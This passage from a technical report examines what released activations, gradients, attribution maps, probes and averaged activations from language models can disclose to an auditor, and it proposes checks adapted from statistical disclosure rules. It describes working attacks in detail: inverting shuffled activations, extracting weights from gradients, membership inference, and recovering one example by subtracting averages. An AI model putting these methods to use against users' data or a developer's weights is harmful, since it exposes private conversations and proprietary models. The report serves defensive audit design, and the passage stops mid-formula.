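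Other schemes shuffle the numbers within each activation so that an outside company can run a model without reading the text. *CENTAUR* (2024), which proposes one such scheme, stated that nobody had broken shuffled activations. Thomas and colleagues broke them five months later. Shuffling changes the order of the numbers but not their values, so they sorted the numbers in both the target activation and the activation from their guess before comparing the two. Even when the order of the tokens was also secret, they recovered at least 97.6% of texts perfectly.

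They then tested several ways to disrupt the attack on Gemma-2-2B. In this table, an overlap of 1 means the reconstruction matches the original text. The last column gives the model's score on a general benchmark as a percentage of the unaltered model's score. Values slightly above 100% are due to chance.

| Change | Overlap without shuffling | Overlap with numbers and tokens shuffled | Model performance |
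|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Slight noise in the input vectors (standard deviation 0.01) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Stronger noise (0.1) | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| A random vector before the text | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Shuffling the numbers in each vector and adding slight noise stopped this attack without measurably degrading the model, although Thomas and colleagues warn that a better attack might still succeed. This defense would be useless for most audits, because a probe can't work if the order differs from vector to vector.

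Without shuffling, only strong noise protected the text. Dong and colleagues added noise to the input vectors of Llama-3-8B and measured the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the score fell below 40%, while inversion worked almost as well as before. Noise of 0.05 or more defeated the inversion but also reduced the model to guessing. They also added noise directly to the activations, using a standard method from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a release reveals about any one record. The text was still recoverable at noise levels that seriously damaged the model.

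These experiments tested whether the model could continue its computation from the altered activations. An auditor who has already recorded the activations doesn't need the model to continue. A probe might tolerate noise that ruins the model's MMLU score, particularly if the probe detects a strong signal, so the studies don't show how far noise reduces the activations' value for analysis. The checker could measure this directly by training the auditor's probe on the noisy activations and comparing its accuracy with that of the original probe.

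Setting random numbers in the activations to zero also damaged the model more than it damaged the inversion. When Dong and colleagues zeroed at least 70% of each activation, the model scored close to chance on MMLU, but the reconstructed text still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity of meaning. Text with that score is only partly reconstructed. In their attack on the medical model, a similarity score of 72 went with a token score of 43. A partial reconstruction might still reveal what a patient had asked about.

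### Releasing less of each activation

An auditor who needs only a few properties of each activation could project it to a few dimensions by replacing its 4,096 numbers with a few weighted sums. A probe score is a projection to one dimension. Thomas and colleagues argue that a single random sum might be enough for their attack. They prove that such a sum has at least a 32% chance of keeping two vectors apart by 1/64 of their original distance, where distance is the sum of the differences between their entries. They did not test the attack on random sums.

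A single 16-bit number can't distinguish all 128,000 tokens in a vocabulary, but if a language model has narrowed the next token to 100 plausible candidates, about 7 bits are enough to choose between them. A precise probe score for every token of a user's conversation could therefore disclose much of the text to someone able to run the model. A yes-or-no label for the whole conversation provides one bit and is usually enough for the auditor to report how often a behaviour occurs.

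Pooling, which averages the activations of all the tokens in a text, prevents the attacker from matching tokens one by one. The average still describes a single conversation, though, so it isn't a safe statistic. Research on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole passage, shows the risk. Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of the words from such vectors in 2020, according to Dai and colleagues. Vec2Text, a 2023 method, trained a model to repeatedly revise its guess at the hidden text until the two had nearly the same embedding. Embedding models learn to preserve meaning, so these results may overstate how well the methods would work on pooled activations from a language model. Pooling also removes information about where in the text a behaviour occurred.

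The auditor could instead release activations for widely spaced tokens. *Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version of the work by Thomas and colleagues, proposes dividing a text's tokens among several computers and reports that this resisted their attack and earlier ones. If an audit released every tenth token's activation, an attacker with 100 plausible guesses per token would have to search 100¹⁰ combinations for each gap. This estimate applies only to token-by-token search, and a network trained on examples might recover the meaning without finding every token.

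Similarity scores seem safer because they contain no activations at all. An auditor might report that a user's message had a similarity of 0.8 to a known example of fraud. But if *r* is the known example's activation and *h* the user's, the usual score is

(*r*·*h*)/(‖*r*‖ ‖*h*‖),

which gives one linear equation about the direction of *h*. Someone who knows the activations of 4,096 linearly independent examples, and has the user's similarity to each, can solve for that direction exactly. A few scores reveal much less, provided that the auditor can't keep choosing new examples. Otherwise the auditor could submit guesses at the message and keep changing them to raise the score. Rounding the scores and fixing the list of examples in advance would make this harder, but no experiment here shows how many scores are safe.

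Before approving any of these reduced releases, a checker could try to recover the original text from it. The checker has the full model and knows the original text, so it can run the strongest known attack and measure how much of the text the attack recovers. Like the membership test suggested earlier for audits, this is a proposal by analogy, not an established practice. A failed attack would not prove the release safe, since the shuffled activations in *CENTAUR* had withstood every published attack when the scheme appeared. For real users' conversations, it is safer to keep the individual activations inside the protected environment and run the analysis there. If the auditor needs to take activations away, it can write similar conversations and release the activations from those.

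## Attribution maps and gradients

The numbers behind an attribution map are often gradients, and a gradient can contain the model's weights. This risk is easy to miss because the map is usually shown as text with the important words shaded, which looks much safer to release than a file of activations.

### How the scores are calculated

Suppose a model with two inputs computes *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, so the input (4, 1) gives an output of 10. The input gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input changes, which here is (3, −2). Gradient times input multiplies each component of the gradient by its corresponding input value, giving (12, −2).

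Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline *b*, such as all zeros. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance between them:

scoreᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × (average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ between *b* and *x*).

The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). In the example they are again 12 and −2, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere.

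An auditor can compute perturbation scores without gradients by changing or deleting part of the input and recording how the output changes. For instance, replacing the 4 with 0 lowers the output by 12. LIME, a popular method, makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Shapley values average each part's effect over all combinations of the other parts. These scores reveal no more than the outputs used to compute them, which anyone who can query the model could collect.

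Words don't vary continuously, so for a language model the auditor calculates the gradient with respect to the vector that the model looks up for each token. Each token's gradient has 4,096 numbers. The auditor usually multiplies each one by the matching number in the token's vector and adds up the results to get one score.

### When a map contains the weights

The gradient in the example, (3, −2), is the entire model. Any linear model *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* has the gradient *w* for every input, so a single gradient discloses all its weights. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't hide the weights from anyone who knows the input, since they can divide 12 by 4 to recover the weight 3.

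The last step of a language model is linear too. It computes the logits as *z* = *Uh*, where *h* is the final activation, so the gradient of one token's logit with respect to *h* is that token's row of *U*. Gradients for all 50,000 vocabulary tokens at a single position would reveal all 205 million weights of *U*. Because these gradients are the same for every prompt, they can't help explain a particular reply, and a checker can refuse to release them without hindering the audit.

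Gradients recorded on both sides of an inner layer are also disclosive. If *y* = *Wx*, then

∂*f*/∂*x* = *W*ᵀ(∂*f*/∂*y*),

which gives linear equations in *W* just as a pair of activations does. A register that keeps the two sides of a layer apart would have to cover gradients as well as activations.

Non-linear networks hide their weights better. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network of such units is linear wherever the same units are on. Take

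*f*(*x*) = 2·ReLU(3*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 5·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

At (2, 1) both units are on, and the gradient is (6, 2) + (5, −5) = (11, −3). At (1, 2) only the first unit is on, and the gradient is (6, 2). Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves (5, −5), the second unit's weights multiplied by its output weight. In a deeper network, the gradient within each region is a product of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows for inactive units set to zero.

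Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, turned this kind of subtraction into a method for recovering a network with *d* inputs and one layer of *h* ReLU units:

1. Draw a random line through the space of inputs. It crosses each unit's boundary, where that unit switches on or off, exactly once.
2. Search along the line by repeated halving for two very close points with different gradients. Probably only one unit switches between them, so the difference is that unit's weights, apart from the sign.
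3. Continue along the line until every unit has turned up.
4. Query a few more points and solve linear equations to find the signs.

They proved that this recovers an exactly equivalent network, with probability 1 − *δ*, from a number of queries proportional to *h* log(*h*/*δ*).

The number of inputs, *d*, doesn't appear in that formula. Adding an input gives every unit another weight but also makes every gradient one number longer. The network has *h*(*d* + 1) weights and each gradient contains *d* numbers, so about *h* gradients could hold all the weights. An output is a single number however long the input is, so a recipient with only outputs needs about *dh* of them. For 4,096 inputs and 1,000 units, that is about 4.1 million outputs, compared with tens of thousands of gradients.

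The theorem assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more units than inputs. A language model's feed-forward block typically has more units, for example 16,384 for 4,096 inputs. But the proof uses this assumption only to find the signs, so having more units than inputs gives limited protection.

Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers to match both the outputs and the gradients of the originals. For a small network that recognised handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradients, while a copy trained only on outputs needed 1,000 of them. On small colour photographs, the same type of network needed 100 gradients or 10,000 outputs. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, gave practically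 no protection.

### How far this extends to transformers

In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, attention makes the gradient change continuously with the input rather than region by region, so the difference between two nearby gradients doesn't isolate one unit. The gradient also passes back through every layer, so each number in it combines weights from across the model.

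The closest theoretical results use outputs instead of gradients. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* shows how to recover one attention head from about *d*² outputs. When the input has only two tokens, the head's division of attention depends on a single number, which the recipient can work out from the output. Each output then gives one linear equation in the head's weights.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, extended this to *H* heads, using 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 outputs. They also added a simple feed-forward block. If the recipient reverses the sign of every input vector, the attention pattern stays the same, because each attention score multiplies two vectors whose signs both change. Since

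ReLU(*u*) − ReLU(−*u*) = *u*,

subtracting one output from the other removes the non-linear function and leaves the attention heads to solve for.

For a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, their formula gives about 2.1 billion outputs. A gradient contains 4,096 numbers per token instead of one, so using gradients might reduce that total by a factor of thousands, but neither paper analyses them. Both methods also require chosen vectors instead of ordinary text.

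The need for precise outputs is a further obstacle. Kim and Kim recovered eight heads at a width of 128, but they used outputs accurate to 180 digits. They then rounded the outputs to 64 bits, which is still more precise than the 16-bit format most language models use. At a width of just 3, the method recovered two heads in 99 of 100 trials, four heads in one trial, and eight heads in none.

Less evidence exists about copying a transformer approximately. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 attacks that use explanations. They found that most concerned tables or images, with little mature work on text or language models. The main reason to withhold a transformer's raw gradients is therefore how much information they contain, rather than a demonstrated theft.

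### From a full gradient to a shaded page

An auditor rarely needs the raw gradient. The table shows how much smaller the alternatives are for a 200-token prompt, a width of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers.

| Release | Numbers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of all 50,000 logits | 41 billion | 655 billion bits |
| Gradient of one logit | 819,200 | 13.1 million bits |
| One score per token | 200 | 3,200 bits |
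| Heat map with five shades | 200 | 464 bits |
| The five highest-scoring tokens, in no order | 5 | 31 bits |

Statistical agencies do something similar when they merge ages into bands or round the figures in a table, though applying the idea to attribution maps is an analogy, not an established practice. Here, merging removes far more information than rounding. Adding up each token's 4,096 numbers reduces the information by a factor of 4,096, and rounding the scores to five shades reduces it by a further factor of seven.

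The 205 million weights in *U* take up about 3.3 billion bits. Conveying that much information would take at least 250 full gradients or 7 million five-shade heat maps. A checker can therefore approve ordinary numbers of heat maps without worrying that someone will use them to calculate the weights.

Imitating a model takes less information than recovering its weights. In work reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, training a copy on attribution maps as well as predictions improved its accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on small photographs. Those maps scored whole images in detail, so a coarser map would presumably help less. Adding a small disturbance to such maps was a poor substitute for making them coarser, since in another reviewed study it changed the copy's accuracy by less than 0.7 points.

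Rounding matters more when the prompt is a real user's message. A heat map normally appears over the text itself, so the auditor would have to remove the words first, and the scores alone might still disclose them. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ),

where *m*ᵢ is the input's average value. Anyone who knows *w*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ can solve for *x*ᵢ. Luo and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, didn't need to know the model. They sent their own records to commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, learned how the explanations related to the records, and then estimated other people's records from their explanations.

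Text has many more possible values than a column in a table. Choosing among 100 plausible candidates for each of 200 tokens takes about 1,330 bits. The unrounded scores could hold that much information. A five-shade map could not, but it could still help someone confirm a guess at the whole message.

### Detecting training records from explanations

A map can also reveal whether its input was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested this with a simple attack. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the training records, so small changes to those records have little effect on the prediction. The attacker therefore calculates the variance of the numbers in the gradient and guesses that a record was in the training data if the variance is low.

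The rule worked on two of the six datasets, shopping histories with 600 features and Texas hospital stays with 6,170. Both models had overfitted: the shopping model was 100% accurate on training records but 75% on new ones, and the hospital model was 98% and 52% accurate. On census records and diabetes patients, where accuracy on training and new records was nearly equal, the attack did no better than guessing. It also failed on photographs, although those models had overfitted badly, because the variance differed too much from one image to the next.

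An attacker who already knew the model's error on a record gained nothing from the explanation. An auditor with logits can usually calculate that error, so a gradient may add little to the membership risk. An attribution map matters more to that risk when the recipient has no other output.

The membership attacks on SmoothGrad and LIME did no better than guessing, but SmoothGrad didn't protect the weights from Milli and colleagues' attack. A checker therefore needs to test separately for leaks of membership and of weights.

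Later attacks are stronger. Oksuz and colleagues describe one that changes the pixels an explanation ranks as most or least important and measures how the model's confidence falls. It identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. Some of that success came from the repeated queries, since a version without explanations also beat older attacks. *DeepLeak* (2026) measured leakage across 15 explanation methods, then reduced it by clipping, masking or adding noise to the explanations. According to the review, this removed 46.5% to 95% of the leakage and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average.

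### Gradients with respect to the weights

An auditor might also ask for the gradient that developers use in training. It contains one number for every weight in the model and can almost directly disclose the text it was computed from.

For a linear layer *y* = *Wx*, let *δ*ₜ be the rate at which the error changes with the layer's output at token *t*. The gradient for *W* is then

*δ*₁*x*₁ᵀ + *δ*₂*x*₂ᵀ + … + *δ*ₙ*x*ₙᵀ.

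Every row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the tokens' input vectors, so with a single token, every row is a multiple of that token's vector. With 200 tokens, the sums fill only a small part of a 4,096-dimensional space. If the layer takes the tokens' original vectors as input, an attacker can go through the vocabulary and keep the tokens whose vectors lie in that part.

The same formula applies to *U*. For a single token, its gradient contains the final activation and the model's prediction errors, each up to a scale factor. A recipient therefore has something close to both the input and the output of *U* for the same token, which is the combination they could use to solve for the matrix.

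Most research on recovering text this way concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model and exchange gradients instead of data. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the standard attack. The attacker has the model and adjusts random input vectors until they produce the observed gradient. The most recent versions search over actual tokens or analyse the attention matrices, and some recover the text almost perfectly.

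Combining texts in a gradient protects them less than a threshold rule implies. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, recovered meaningful text from gradients that combined 128 texts, far more than a threshold of ten would require. The rule works for a mean wage because one number can't hold many people's wages, but a gradient with billions of numbers has room for every text.

*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) also describes an active attack, in which the attacker plants weights designed to make the gradient more revealing. An auditor with permission to fine-tune the model might be able to do something similar. It is safer to keep gradients computed on users' conversations or private training documents inside the protected environment and release only a summary, such as the overall size of the gradient for each group of texts.

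### Tracing an output to its training documents

Training-data attribution asks which training documents led the model to produce an output. If *L*(*y*) is the model's error on an output *y*, the influence of a document *x* is

*I*(*x*) = *L*(*y*) after training without *x* − *L*(*y*) after training with *x*.

A large positive value means the document helped the model produce *y*. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the difference with influence functions, which use gradients.

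Training-data attribution usually produces a list of the most influential documents, which discloses training data by design. Shokri and colleagues measured how often a training record appeared in the explanation of the model's prediction for that record, using small classifiers with about 2,000 training records each.

| Training data | Top record released | Top 5 released | Top 10 released |
|---|---|---|---|
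| Photographs of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |

Unusual records were often more exposed. With five records released, the hospital explanations revealed the record of every child under ten. Among the photographs, 84% of those containing birds appeared in their own explanations.

They also tried to recover whole datasets by choosing queries on which the records already found had no influence, so that new ones had to appear. This recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs, each as the 2,048 numbers that represented it. It recovered only about 90 of the 2,000 census records and 80 of the 2,000 patient records, because the method can find only roughly as many records as there are features.

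An auditor could instead report total influence by category, for example how much of it came from websites about exams. The rules for statistical tables would then apply almost unchanged, because each total has countable contributors. A checker could require at least ten documents per category, treat copies of one document as a single contributor, and refuse a total that comes mostly from one contributor. That last check, known as a dominance rule, would need the same caution as it does for company profits and losses, because influence can be negative. This use of the rules is only a proposal. The developer would still have to decide whether the categories reveal too much about how it chose its training data.

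### Graphs of internal components

An attribution graph shows which components inside a model contributed to an output and how they affected one another. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method that replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a transcoder, a more readable network trained to reproduce their behaviour. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the transcoder features active on the prompt, the possible output tokens, and error terms for what the transcoder failed to reproduce.

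The software holds the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at their values for the prompt, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of the connection from feature *s* to feature *t* as

*A* = *a*·*v*,

where *a* is the activation of *s* and *v* is the virtual weight, the amount by which *t* changes for each unit of *s*. If a graph prints both *A* and *a*, the reader can divide to get *v*. A connection of 2 from a feature with an activation of 4 has a virtual weight of 0.5. If another prompt gives a connection of 3 and an activation of 6, the reader has probably found a fixed property of the model.

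| Published element | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Token nodes | The prompt alone |
| Feature activations and logits | The model's response to this prompt |
| Connection strength, *A* | An activation multiplied by a virtual weight |
| Virtual weight along a direct path | Fixed weights, apart from a scaling factor for the prompt |
| Virtual weight through attention | Fixed weights and this prompt's attention pattern |
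| Global map of connections | Fixed weights |

A global map shows how features connect across all prompts, and it needs a stricter check than a graph for one prompt. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a version that adjusts each virtual weight according to how often the two features it connects are active together, so the map depends on the texts used to measure that frequency as well as on the model's weights.

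Most of the fixed strengths come partly from the transcoder, which only approximates the model, but they still describe how the model works. Paths through attention use the model's own weights. A graph that labels features by layer may also disclose an architectural detail, the number of layers in the model.

A complete graph can be very large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features. Those features could still have up to 28 million connections, 34 times as many numbers as the full input gradient for a 200-token prompt. Researchers then prune the graph to make it readable. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95% of the remaining effect between nodes.

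Pruning also reduces what the graph discloses, although it keeps the strongest connections. A checker could ask the auditor to draw those connections in three thicknesses, leave out the activations, and label layers only as early, middle or late. Leaving out the activations works like secondary suppression in a table. The auditor could still show which features led to the reply.

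## Probe weights and averaged activations as summaries of examples

A probe or a mean-difference vector condenses many examples into one list of numbers, much as a regression or an average condenses many people's records. Statistical disclosure rules therefore fit these outputs better than they fit raw activations or attribution maps, but applying them here is still an analogy and not an established practice.

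The rules protect the examples, so they matter only when the recipient shouldn't see those examples, as with users' conversations and training documents. *Genesis Steering* (2026), for instance, describes mean-difference vectors computed from refusals and compliant responses in a model's own fine-tuning data. Releasing such a vector would disclose a summary of the developer's training data.

### A probe as a weighted sum

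Let *h*ᵢ be the activation for transcript *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 for a test and 0 for ordinary use. A logistic probe turns *w*·*h*ᵢ + *b* into a probability, *p*ᵢ, that the transcript is a test. Training software usually minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, (*λ*/2)‖*w*‖², that keeps the coefficients small. This penalty is called regularisation. At the minimum, the two parts balance:

*λw* = (*y*₁ − *p*₁)*h*₁ + … + (*y*ₙ − *p*ₙ)*h*ₙ.

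Dividing by *λ* gives *w* = Σ *α*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, where *α*ᵢ = (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/*λ*. The probe's weight vector is a weighted sum of its training activations, and the examples it fits worst count the most. With *λ* = 1, a test (*y* = 1) to which the probe assigns probability 0.95 contributes 0.05 times its activation, while one assigned 0.3 contributes 0.7 times its activation.

A support vector machine gives a weight *α*ᵢ of exactly zero to every example it classifies correctly and outside the margin, so only the remaining examples, the support vectors, determine the classifier. A linear one can run on *w* and *b* alone, so the auditor should release only those. Even so, a probe trained on 400 transcripts might be a weighted sum of just six activations, which would fail a threshold of ten. This can also happen with logistic probes. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023)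 cites a proof that gradient descent on the logistic error leads a linear classifier to the same solution as a support vector machine. A checker should therefore count only the examples with a meaningful *α*ᵢ, not every example in the training set.

### Why most probes fail the degrees-of-freedom rule

A probe with 4,097 coefficients needs 4,107 examples to have ten residual degrees of freedom. Researchers often fit probes to a few hundred examples, so most probes would fall short of that. Counting each token as an example wouldn't help, because each conversation counts as one record.

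Regularisation makes the count of 4,097 misleading, because the penalty stops the probe from using all its coefficients freely. For ridge regression, which is linear regression with the same penalty, statisticians calculate the effective degrees of freedom as

1 + Σ *d*ⱼ²/(*d*ⱼ² + *λ*).

The *d*ⱼ are the singular values of the mean-centered activations, and the 1 accounts for the intercept. Directions in which the activations vary strongly count almost fully, and those in which they vary little hardly count.

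Four hundred activations can vary around their average in at most 399 directions. Suppose *d*ⱼ² is 900 in 50 of them and 1 in the other 349, and *λ* is 100. The probe then uses about 50 effective degrees of freedom (1 + 45 + 3.5), leaving 350 of the 400. With *λ* near zero, the same probe would use all 400 and could fit any labels exactly.

An exact fit to the labels is less serious for a probe than for a wage regression, because it exposes labels rather than someone's wage. A label that marks a transcript as a test, for example, is hardly secret.

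Some labels are sensitive, such as whether the developer banned a user. Suppose an auditor has the text of 5,000 conversations and can compute their activations, but the developer supplies the labels inside the protected environment. A linear regression on one layer has 903 residual degrees of freedom, so it passes. Its coefficients give the auditor 4,097 equations about 5,000 unknown labels. A regression on a second layer also passes and gives another 4,097, and the two sets together are normally enough to solve for every label. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) combines several linear or logistic regressions in this way to recover a secret column of data, even when the coefficients are noisy.

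### Rebuilding activations from a fitted model

Recovering the activations is much harder than recovering the labels. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) studied a simple type of model with *p* adjustable numbers, trained on *n* examples of *d* numbers each. The model could memorise the labels once *p* reached *n*, but an attacker could reconstruct the examples only once *p* was larger than *d* × *n*. If the same law holds roughly for probes, a linear probe on 400 activations has ten times as many coefficients as it needs to memorise the labels, but it would need about 1.6 million before an attacker could reconstruct the activations. A probe could therefore fail the degrees-of-freedom rule by thousands without disclosing any example.

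A slightly larger model can cross the higher threshold. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on small classifiers trained on embeddings of 100 photographs. Each embedding had 768 numbers. Each classifier had one hidden layer of 500 units and about 385,000 adjustable numbers, five times as many as the 100 embeddings contain in total. The attack searched for embeddings whose gradients had a weighted sum equal to the classifier's weights, which is the non-linear version of *w* = Σ *α*ᵢ*h*ᵢ.

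The researchers turned the best candidates back into images, and many clearly resembled the training photographs. They could also find good candidates without the training data by grouping 25,000 candidates and looking at the largest groups. The attack worked best on examples near the decision boundary and worked poorly against linear classifiers, possibly because those have too few parameters.

An auditor who added a hidden layer of 500 units to the 400-transcript probe would be fitting about 2 million parameters to 1.6 million activation values. A checker should treat the result as a trained model and test it with attacks before release, even if the auditor calls it a probe.

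Such attacks still depend on what the attacker already knows. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) showed that many different training sets explain the same weights equally well. Merging two similar training points into one between them, or splitting one into two, often produces another such set. Some of these alternatives are arbitrarily far from the true points if the true points don't span the whole space, and 400 activations of width 4,096 can't. But the recipient of a probe may have a good way to narrow the alternatives, because a real activation must come from some text, and anyone who can run the model can test whether a candidate does.

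Knowing the other examples is better still. If the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, the differences *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ add up to zero. Someone who has the probe and every example but the last can calculate all the other differences, and therefore the last one too. The equation for *λw* then gives

*h*ₙ = [*λw* − (*y*₁ − *p*₁)*h*₁ − … − (*y*ₙ₋₁ − *p*ₙ₋₁)*h*ₙ₋₁]/(*y*ₙ − *p*ₙ).

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) proved that this kind of exact recovery works for linear, ridge and logistic regression, whether or not the model overfits. A probe fitted to 5,000 examples can still reveal one of them, even though it passes the degrees-of-freedom rule. They also attacked small neural networks, but the attack failed if the attacker didn't know the random initial weights. A regularised linear probe doesn't have that protection, because it reaches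 the same solution from any starting point.

This could happen in an audit if the auditor supplied 399 transcripts and the developer added one real conversation. Rounding helps somewhat. If the missing example is a test and the probe rates it at 0.999, the divisor is 0.001, which multiplies any rounding error by 1,000. It is safer to count only examples that the recipient doesn't know toward the threshold. If the developer added ten conversations instead of one, the same subtraction would give only a weighted sum of ten activations.

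### Subtracting one average from another

Averages are easier to take apart than probes because every example has the same weight. If *m*₅₀ is the average activation over 50 conversations and *m*₄₉ is the average after dropping one of them, then

50·*m*₅₀ − 49·*m*₄₉ = *h*₅₀.

Given the average activation over 50 conversations and the average over 49 of them, an attacker can multiply each average by its count and subtract to get the dropped conversation's activation exactly, and may be able to turn that back into text. For example, if one entry is 0.31 in the first average and 0.29 in the second, the missing entry is 50 × 0.31 − 49 × 0.29 = 15.5 − 14.21 = 1.29. Doing this for every entry recovers all 4,096 numbers in the activation, using the same subtraction that exposes one salary in a table of wages.

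Mean-difference vectors have the same weakness. Suppose an auditor releases one vector based on 50 tests and another based on 49 of them, using the same ordinary transcripts for both. Subtracting 49 times the second vector from 50 times the first gives the missing test's activation minus the ordinary average. If the auditor has also published that average, a reader can add it back to recover the activation.

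Rounding each average to two decimal places leaves a typical error of about 0.2 in each recovered entry. Many activations are no larger than that, so a reader couldn't rely on any single entry. But an attacker testing a guess at the text compares all 4,096 entries together, and independent errors largely cancel out. A safer approach is for the checker to record which examples went into each average and refuse a second average if its set of examples differs by fewer than ten. Two probes whose training sets differ by one example are harder to exploit than two such averages, because dropping an example also changes how much every other example contributes to the probe.

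### When one activation dominates

For an average *m* over *n* examples, a checker could measure example *i*'s share as

*s*ᵢ = (*h*ᵢ·*m*)/(*n* *m*·*m*).

The shares sum to one because the activations sum to *nm*. Fifty identical examples would each have a 2% share. For a probe, the equivalent share is *α*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ·*w*)/(*w*·*w*).

Language models can produce extremely unequal shares. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few entries are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. These massive activations appear in a few fixed positions of the vector and only on certain tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, those are the first token and the first full stop or line break.

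Suppose an auditor averages the activation of the last token in 50 prompts. Forty-nine end with a question mark, and one ends with its first full stop. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every entry be 0.2 except for a single 2,622 in the odd one out. The average for that position is (2,622 + 49 × 0.2)/50, or about 52.6, and

*s* = (2,622 × 52.6 + 4,095 × 0.2²)/(50 × (52.6² + 4,095 × 0.2²)) ≈ 0.94.

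One prompt accounts for 94% of the average, so any sensible dominance rule would block it. But massive activations act as constants, so the 2,622 behind that share shows that the token was probably a full stop and reveals almost nothing about the words before it. Across 100 texts, Sun and colleagues found that the largest entry averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of only 141. Replacing the massive activations with their average values had almost no effect on the model's performance, while setting them to zero ruined it. A checker should leave those positions out before calculating the shares. In this example, each prompt's share is then 2%.

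The dominant entries may reveal more about the weights. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B to the feed-forward block of the second layer. When one number in the block's input is large, the output approaches a multiple of a fixed direction, which lies within about 0.3 degrees of one column of the block's last weight matrix. An average of the block's outputs over tokens where that number is large would nearly reproduce the column's 2,048 weights, apart from their scale.

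In the other five models that Mao and colleagues examined, two or three similar columns are mixed together. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations build up over many layers in models such as OPT, which presumably makes any single column harder to see. One column is a tiny part of a model, but averaging over more examples wouldn't hide it, because every example contains the same column.

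### Capping each example's influence

Shares can be negative when an example points away from the average, which makes a dominance rule less reliable. A checker can avoid this by limiting the length of each contribution before averaging. Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*, did this for mean-difference vectors. For each prompt, they subtracted the activation for an unwanted answer from the activation for a wanted one. They shortened any difference that exceeded a set length and rescaled the differences so that the maximum length was 1. They then took the average and added random noise.

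The result satisfies differential privacy, where a smaller number *ε* means stronger protection. With the same amount of noise in five layers, *ε* was 2.0 for 1,000 examples and 6.6 for 290. Protection grows steadily with the number of examples instead of starting at a threshold.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether someone could detect an example from the behaviour of a steered model. They planted one of two invented place names in a set of 1,000 examples, steered the model with the resulting vector, and counted how often the name appeared in 100 answers. The table shows the error rates over 1,000 trials.

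| Model | Vector | Wrongly reported the name as present | Missed the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Ordinary | 4% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2 7B | Capped, with noise | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Ordinary | 2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Capped, with noise | 9% | 50% |

The ordinary vectors leaked the name even though the set was a hundred times the size that a threshold of ten requires. Invented names are unusually easy to recognise, so a typical sentence would probably be harder to detect. But the attacker saw only the model's answers, while an auditor would have the vector itself.

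The protected vectors steered the models about as well as the ordinary ones. They would be less useful to an auditor who wanted to study the vectors themselves, because at a width of 4,096 the added noise has a length of about 1.3, while the average it hides has a length of at most 1.

### A regression that returns the model's weights

A probe that separates test transcripts from ordinary-use transcripts reveals little about the model's weights. The probe's weights reflect where the activations from the two kinds of transcript lie, and no simple formula connects the probe's weights to particular weights in the model.

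That changes if the auditor replaces the label with a number that the model itself computes. Let *h* be the vector that enters a feed-forward block. Before the non-linear function, a neuron in the block computes

*t* = *u*·*h* + *c*,

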